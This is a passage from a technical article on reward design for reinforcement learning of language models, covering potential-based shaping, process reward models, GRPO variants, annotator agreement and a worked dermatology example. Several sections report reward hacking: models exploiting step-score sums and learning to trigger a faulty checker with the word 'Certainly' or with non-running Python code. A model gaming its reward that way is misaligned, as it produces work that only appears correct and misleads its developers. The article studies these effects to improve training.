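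The potential can still affect how quickly a model learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one slows it because the learner has to correct those estimates. If the potential is the chance of success, the extra reward is the measure of progress described earlier. The theorem about the best possible policy does not cover the policy a model has reached when its developer stops training, so bad labels can slow learning enough to leave a worse model.

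### Where the guarantee fails

The final potential has to be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two goals, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing. If the worthless goal has a final potential of 1,000 and the valuable one has 10, the learner gets more reward by choosing the worthless goal. In the four rollouts, leaving out the final drop to zero would give A 1.4 points, B 0.9, C 0.4 and D −0.3. Apart from a constant, these are the ordinary sums of outcome and step score.

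*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives its reward from the same theory, but its extra rewards add up to the reasoning score of the finished response. That score differs between responses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

An ordinary PRM score also breaks the conditions, because it rewards the quality of each step rather than the change from one state to the next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that adding up the step scores is a main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Using the lowest remaining score instead reduces reward hacking but doesn't restore the guarantee.

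GRPO can break the cancellation even if the developer uses the right formula. When GRPO gives each whole rollout one score, however, the extra rewards add up to the same total for every rollout, so subtracting the group's average removes them. This is safe, but it also prevents the step scores from speeding up learning.

GRPO's step-by-step version has a different problem, because it standardises the step rewards before adding them up. Suppose two solutions have 2 and 6 steps, and the extra rewards in each add up to −0.5. The average over all eight steps is −0.125. After GRPO subtracts this average from every step, the short solution's total is −0.25 and the long one's is +0.25, so the longer solution gets a bonus only because it has more steps.

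Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, avoid this standardisation, partly because of its length bias. They train agents to repair software. The potential they use depends on which relevant files the agent has seen and which tests the program passes, not on anyone's opinion of the agent's reasoning. The agent loses points when it breaks a working feature, so it can't gain overall by breaking the feature and then repairing it.

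But their method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. The final potential isn't zero, and each action gets only a fraction of the credit for later changes. When agents write a whole program from scratch, the method also limits how much a single action can earn, so an agent that makes ten tests pass with one edit gets credit for three, while one that takes ten edits gets credit for all ten. *SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount with the length of the reasoning, so its extra rewards need not cancel exactly. These changes may be useful, but developers who make them need experiments to show that bad potentials do no lasting harm.

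### Comparing the designs

The table assumes standard GRPO and, for shaping, that the theorem's conditions hold.

| Design | Can a wrong answer beat a right one? | Can training penalise a flawed route to a right answer? | Do step scores help when every attempt fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | No | Yes, if enough of the other answers are right | No |
| Filtering | No | No, but it can leave the solution out | No |
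| VeriGate | No | No | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | No | No | No, though they can in methods that learn from each step separately |

Of these designs, only gating directly rewards sound reasoning among right answers, so it suits a developer who cares about the steps for their own sake. VeriGate suits a developer who wants more right answers on problems the model can't yet solve. Filtering has neither advantage, but a disputed label can do less damage because it never becomes part of the reward.

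He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, do nearly the opposite of VeriGate. For right answers, they multiply the step rewards by the group's share of right answers, so these rewards are strongest when the model always succeeds. When every attempt fails, they rely on the outcome alone. They want a model to explore freely while a problem is hard and to tidy up its reasoning once it can solve the problem.

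A developer could combine the two approaches, using gating when at least one answer is right and VeriGate's step rewards when none is. A wrong answer still couldn't score higher than a right one, training could penalise flawed routes, and the hardest problems would provide a signal. But the step labels alone would determine the training signal in every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, as they do in a weighted sum under standard GRPO. The combination makes sense only if the labels are reliable enough to guide training in those groups on their own.

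## Setting the weight from the level of agreement

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how much experts agree about reasoning steps, trains models on the resulting labels and finds the best process weight for each level of agreement. Developers have to work from experiments that altered labels for other purposes, what kappa implies mathematically, and tests on their own cases. The formulas and procedure below are therefore derived from stated assumptions, and the procedure as a whole is untested.

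### Experiments with altered labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded comparisons between responses, gives the closest evidence of how agreement affects a trained scorer. With unaltered labels, the model scored 0.843 on the RewardBench test, where guessing gives about 0.5. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.804, replacing half lowered it to 0.757, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532. If there were only two equally common labels, annotators who each guessed on a random half of the items would have a κ of 0.25. With that share of random labels, the reward model kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

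For step labels, the best evidence comes from comparing noisy and cleaner data. Xie and colleagues corrected their Monte Carlo labels in two ways, which also helped their PRM choose among eight solutions. It picked a right answer for 71.5% of problems when trained on the uncorrected labels and 75.9% after both corrections. A majority vote got 75.8%, so the PRM was worse than voting before the corrections and barely better after them.

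More labels from a dissenting expert may not help much. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict each annotator's labels separately. The models did worse on annotators who disagreed more with the others, but they did not do significantly better on annotators who had labelled more items. These are correlations, and they don't show whether the dissenters were careless or applied different standards.

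In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly altered the answer key. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaces right answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated this on up to 70% of mathematics and science problems, but they got worse at 50% on graph problems, as Llama models did. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a similar contrast in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. One Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerable error rate depends on the model.

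Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, varied the weight instead of the labels. They scored steps with the model's own continuations and added α times the standardised step score to the outcome advantage. Accuracy stayed within three points of outcome-only training with α at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, but ended 12.4 points lower with α at 5. The update from the step scores still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as an independent estimate of the correct update, so the scores had not become misleading. A large weight can therefore do harm even when the step scores are good, so high agreement among experts is not enough to justify one.

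### What kappa implies for a label

Suppose raters accept a known share *a* of the correct steps and a known share *f* of the incorrect ones, and their errors are independent. If a share π of the steps is correct, raters accept a share q = f + Jπ of all steps, where J = a − f. A developer can therefore estimate π as (q − f)/J.

1. With n labels, the observed share accepted has a variance of q(1 − q)/n.
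2. Dividing by J raises the variance of the estimate to q(1 − q)/(J²n).
3. If the labels were perfect, the variance would be π(1 − π)/n.
4. The ratio of the two is q(1 − q)/[J²π(1 − π)], which is 1/κ by the formula that links kappa to J.

An estimate of how often steps are correct therefore needs 1/κ times as many labels to be as precise as one from perfect labels, or four times as many when κ is 0.25.

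Training on a single label raises a different problem, which is how far to believe it. The linear guess with the smallest average squared error is

π + (κ/J) × (label − q),

where the label is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The slope is the covariance of the label with the truth, π(1 − π)J, divided by the label's variance, q(1 − q), and this equals κ/J. Because the label has only two values, the guess is also the exact probability that the step is correct. The factor κ/J is the chance that an accepted step is correct minus the chance that a rejected one is.

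When half the steps are correct and both kinds of error are equally common, κ/J equals √κ. If κ is 0.25, then κ/J is 0.5, and a step with a "correct" vote has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 of being correct.

| κ | Labels needed to match one perfect label | Factor that shrinks a label, √κ | Chance that a "correct" vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
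| 0.46 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 0.69 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 92% |

This table shows only how much to reduce a weight that suits perfect step labels, and nobody knows that weight. If a developer would add α times a perfect step label to the outcome reward, the weight on a single noisy label should be α × κ/J. At a κ of 0.25, an α of 0.5 would fall to 0.25, which lowers λ from one third to 0.2.

The reduction also applies only to raw labels. A probability computed from a panel's votes has already been shrunk, and so have a PRM's scores, though in a different way. A PRM trained on many labels with a κ of 0.25 learns how often raters accept each kind of step, so it gives about 0.75 to a clearly correct step and 0.25 to a clearly wrong one. If the training data included enough similar steps, the random errors have averaged out, and the only remaining effect of the noise is that the scores are too close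 together. Lowering λ for the original disagreement would then count the same noise twice.

A developer could widen the gap again by replacing each label with (label − f)/J. With *a* at 0.75 and *f* at 0.25, "correct" becomes 1.5 and "incorrect" becomes −0.5. Correct steps then average 1 and incorrect steps average 0, but individual labels vary more. Because the labels now span a range of 2, the highest λ that always keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones falls from one half to one third. In general, this limit is J/(1 + J), which is about 0.17 when J is 0.2.

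*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same correction for training on preferences between two responses. If annotators reverse a share ε of the preferences, the corrected loss divides by 1 − 2ε, which equals J when both errors are equally common. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. An error rate of 20% corresponds to a κ of 0.36, and the dermatologists' κ was below that for three of their seven patterns.

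### Random errors slow training or reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask what random errors do to GRPO when the noisy verdict is the only reward. Let p be the probability that the model writes a wrong solution. A right solution's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With a learning rate η, they derive

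dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether training favors right or wrong solutions. If J is positive, wrong solutions disappear over time. If J is zero, training favors neither kind, and if J is negative, wrong solutions replace right ones. The full theorem allows for several kinds of right and wrong solution, which changes the speed of this shift but not its direction. The theorem assumes small updates and fresh rollouts.

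The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with a test suite, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
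| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training clearly goes from helping to harming when J falls below zero. In the balanced case, a J of 0.3 corresponds to a κ of only 0.09, and training still helped a little. So if errors are random, a model can learn from any level of agreement above chance. However, kappa can't show whether J is positive or negative. A J of −0.1 gives a κ of 0.01, which looks like harmless noise, but training on those labels ruined the model.

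Rad and colleagues conclude from their theory that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Their experiment supports the claim about speed better, because 1,410 updates were too few to show where the noisy runs would end. The slowdown is also worse than multiplying the speed by J would suggest. If J is 0.5 and the error rates are equal, their equation implies that a model that is right half the time learns at half speed, but one that is right 90% of the time learns at about a third of full speed. Late in training, the error falls as 1/t² with perfect rewards but as 1/t if the checker sometimes rejects right solutions. Cutting the error to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many updates instead of ten times as many. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore end up with a worse model, even if noise wouldn't change the eventual result.

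In the two runs at 0.3, rejecting right programs did less damage than accepting wrong ones, which seems to contradict this, but the equation can explain it. When only one program in eight is right, false acceptances make the rewards more variable, which raises σ, and learning starts less than half as fast as it does with false rejections. False rejections should do more damage than false acceptances once most programs are right.

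Standard GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. This experiment left the penalty out, and including it changes the conclusion. Training then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty, and the paper shows that a weaker signal leaves more wrong solutions at that point.

The theorem does not cover disputed steps, where the noisy verdict is used alongside a reliable answer check. It comes closest to applying in groups where every answer is right, because only the step reward has an effect there. In those groups, a J above zero should slowly make sound solutions more common, provided the errors are random.

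### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Patterned errors can change J during training. If a model learns to write in the confident style that labellers tend to accept, its solutions will no longer resemble the ones the developer used to measure J before training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an exact checker for arithmetic problems. In one test, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its responses with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. In another test, the checker accepted any response that contained "python", and the model learned to write code that it couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% in the first test and 0.6% in the second, compared with 85.6% for an exact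 checker.

Responses beginning "Certainly" were about as good as others, but responses with Python code were worse, so rewarding the code taught the model to do the task badly. A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage it did. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less damage than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

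False rejections were much less harmful. Even a checker that rejected every answer written in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, got past the language detector by repeating words.

Egashira and colleagues prevented most of the early plateaus by using the exact checker for one update in ten, but they had to use it for one in two to prevent collapse. This is a good reason to keep the answer check in every update and to give it most of the weight. However, their checker judged whole answers, so the proportions may not carry over to step rewards.

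Human errors are probably somewhere between random and exploitable. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that 372 of 600 examples from a data set of questions paired with database queries needed correcting. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. In mathematics, where the wrong answers came from a model, the loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5% with a tenth of the answer key wrong to 9.8% with all of it wrong. Methods that correct for a known error rate did not help, because they assume that every question is equally likely to have a wrong label. The correction that divides by J makes the same assumption.

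Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, though 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used Qwen. Kappa summarizes the rate, so a developer can use it to help decide how much to trust a label, but not to predict how a model will respond to being rewarded for that label.

### Testing whether a feature predicts the diagnosis

For a developer who wants more correct answers, a feature is worth rewarding only if knowing it helps with the answer. The developer can test this using verified diagnoses, even when the feature has no ground truth of its own.

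Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) show how such a test can work in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*. They combined four collections into 20,411 records, each marked for 48 visible features such as scale, plaque or brown colouring. They then trained a classifier to predict one of nine broad groups of skin disease from the features, without the image.

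| Features available to the classifier | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 0.829 |
| Shapes | 16 | 0.711 |
| Colours | 10 | 0.690 |
| Textures | 15 | 0.661 |
| Other | 7 | 0.530 |

Leaving out any single feature made little difference, because others could replace it. The researchers could remove as many as 18 without a significant fall in AUC, or 8 without a fall in average precision, a measure that is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare. A developer who tested features only one at a time might therefore give two overlapping features no weight, although removing both would reduce performance. Testing groups of features as well avoids this mistake.

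The study doesn't report how well experts agreed on the features. For about half the records, a language model extracted the features from written captions, so any feature a caption didn't mention counts as absent. The diagnoses are the collections' own labels, which aren't consistently based on biopsies. The study is more useful as an example of the method than as a source of weights.

A test like this already accounts for label noise. If experts' errors don't depend on the diagnosis, the difference in cancer risk between lesions labelled "present" and "absent" is κ/J times the true difference. Suppose a spoke-wheel raises the chance of carcinoma by 40 percentage points, and a dermatologist's labels for it have a κ of 0.32 and a J of 0.8. The measured difference will be 16 points, and a weight based on it needs no further reduction for disagreement.

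### A worked example

Suppose a developer is training a model to diagnose basal cell carcinoma and to state whether each of four patterns is present. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

The developer first has three dermatologists independently label lesions like those the model will be used on. Three is the minimum for estimating error rates. For each pattern, the developer then counts the disagreements in each direction. If one dermatologist supplies nearly all the extra "present" labels, the three need to agree on a definition of the pattern before the developer calculates a weight.

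Suppose they pass that check, are equally accurate on lesions with and without a pattern, and make independent errors.

| Pattern | Prevalence | Accuracy of each dermatologist | κ | Chance it is present if two of three mark it | If all three mark it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching vessels | 50% | 92% | 0.71 | 92% | 99.9% |
| Ulceration | 35% | 88% | 0.55 | 80% | 99.5% |
| Spoke-wheel | 7% | 90% | 0.32 | 40% | 98% |
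| Blue-grey globules | 16% | 75% | 0.15 | 36% | 84% |

Pooling the votes as probabilities matters most for the last two patterns. Even when two of three dermatologists mark a spoke-wheel, it is more likely absent than present, but a majority vote would train the model to report it.

The next step is the predictive test, which uses new lesions with a verified diagnosis. These must include lesions that the dermatologists considered harmless, or the test will repeat the problem of selective biopsy. Where doctors can't justify a biopsy, a long enough follow-up could verify the diagnosis instead. Suppose the classifier's AUC falls by 0.06 without branching vessels, 0.03 without ulceration, 0.01 without the spoke-wheel, and not at all without globules. Dividing the process reward in the same proportions gives weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The spoke-wheel's weight is the least certain, since it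 could take thousands of cases to tell a loss of 0.01 from chance.

This rule for dividing the reward is convenient but unproven. Park and colleagues give some support for separate weights, since about a quarter of the features in their bird photographs accounted for most of the harm from wrong labels.

The process reward for a solution is then the sum, over the four patterns, of each pattern's weight times the panel's probability that the model's statement about it is right. The model has to mark every pattern "present" or "absent", so it can't raise its score by adding remarks or skipping difficult patterns.

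The developer still has to choose the overall λ by trial. They could train with values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, all below the limit of one half, using several random seeds for each, and compare the diagnoses on verified cases kept out of training. If zero ties with another value, the developer should choose zero, because step labels cost money and the small weights that Singh and colleagues tried made no clear difference to accuracy.

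Weights for separate features have their intended effect only if the developer leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose λ is 0.2 and all eight rollouts in a group have the right diagnosis. Four report a spoke-wheel that two of three dermatologists marked, four report none, and all eight agree on everything else. The process rewards differ by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.02, and the total rewards by 0.004. Standard GRPO turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as those for wrong and right diagnoses in an evenly divided group. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, gives −0.002 and +0.002.

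A falling weight suits this task if the developer wants only right diagnoses. A model choosing between carcinoma and harmless lesions will usually produce some right answers, so the step scores help mainly at the start. A gate would keep rewarding the patterns after they stopped helping.

Finally, the developer decides before training when to stop. During training, the developer periodically tests the model on the same verified cases and tracks the process reward separately. If the process reward keeps rising while accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the developer sets λ to zero and returns to the last good version. With 400 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is two percentage points, so a one-point fall is no reason to act. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure like this beside the training reward, and measuring J again on the model's own solutions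 at the end of training. Monitoring the length of solutions would not be enough, because in the failed run by Singh and colleagues, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while average response length stayed within 1% of that in the successful runs.

### When the explanation is an aim in itself

Now suppose that doctors will read the four statements and rely on them. The predictive test no longer decides the weights. Although globules added nothing to the diagnosis, a false report of them is still an error, and a doctor may have other uses for the sign. The developer might ask the doctors how much each statement matters to them and, if they value all four equally, give each a weight of 0.25. The low kappa for globules doesn't call for a lower weight, because the pooled probabilities already reduce their effect on the score. When two of three dermatologists mark globules, "absent" earns 0.64 and "present"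 earns 0.36, a much smaller difference than when all three agree on a pattern.

At a κ of 0.15, though, money is better spent on improving the labels than on finding the right weight. The dermatologists could discuss examples, merge the sign with a similar one or replace it with a measurement. If they still agree no better than chance, the sign should get no weight in training, and the model should either leave it out of its explanations or present it as disputed. Rewarding the model for matching these labels would teach it to sound certain about the sign even though the labels carry no information about it.

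A gate is now safer than a falling weight because it keeps rewarding sound statements until training ends, but this holds only if the diagnosis is right. The developer can also keep λ above zero even if this lowers accuracy somewhat, but should set the acceptable loss in advance, for example at one percentage point.

The stopping rule needs a second measure, because checking the model against verified diagnoses cannot show whether its explanations are getting worse. Dermatologists who did not supply the training labels should judge a sample of the model's statements without seeing its scores. If κ for those judgments is again 0.15 for globules and 0.71 for branching vessels, the audit will need between six and seven times as many labels for globules as it would if the labels were perfect, but only 1.4 times as many for vessels. The new dermatologists will still approve any habit they share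 with those who supplied the training labels.
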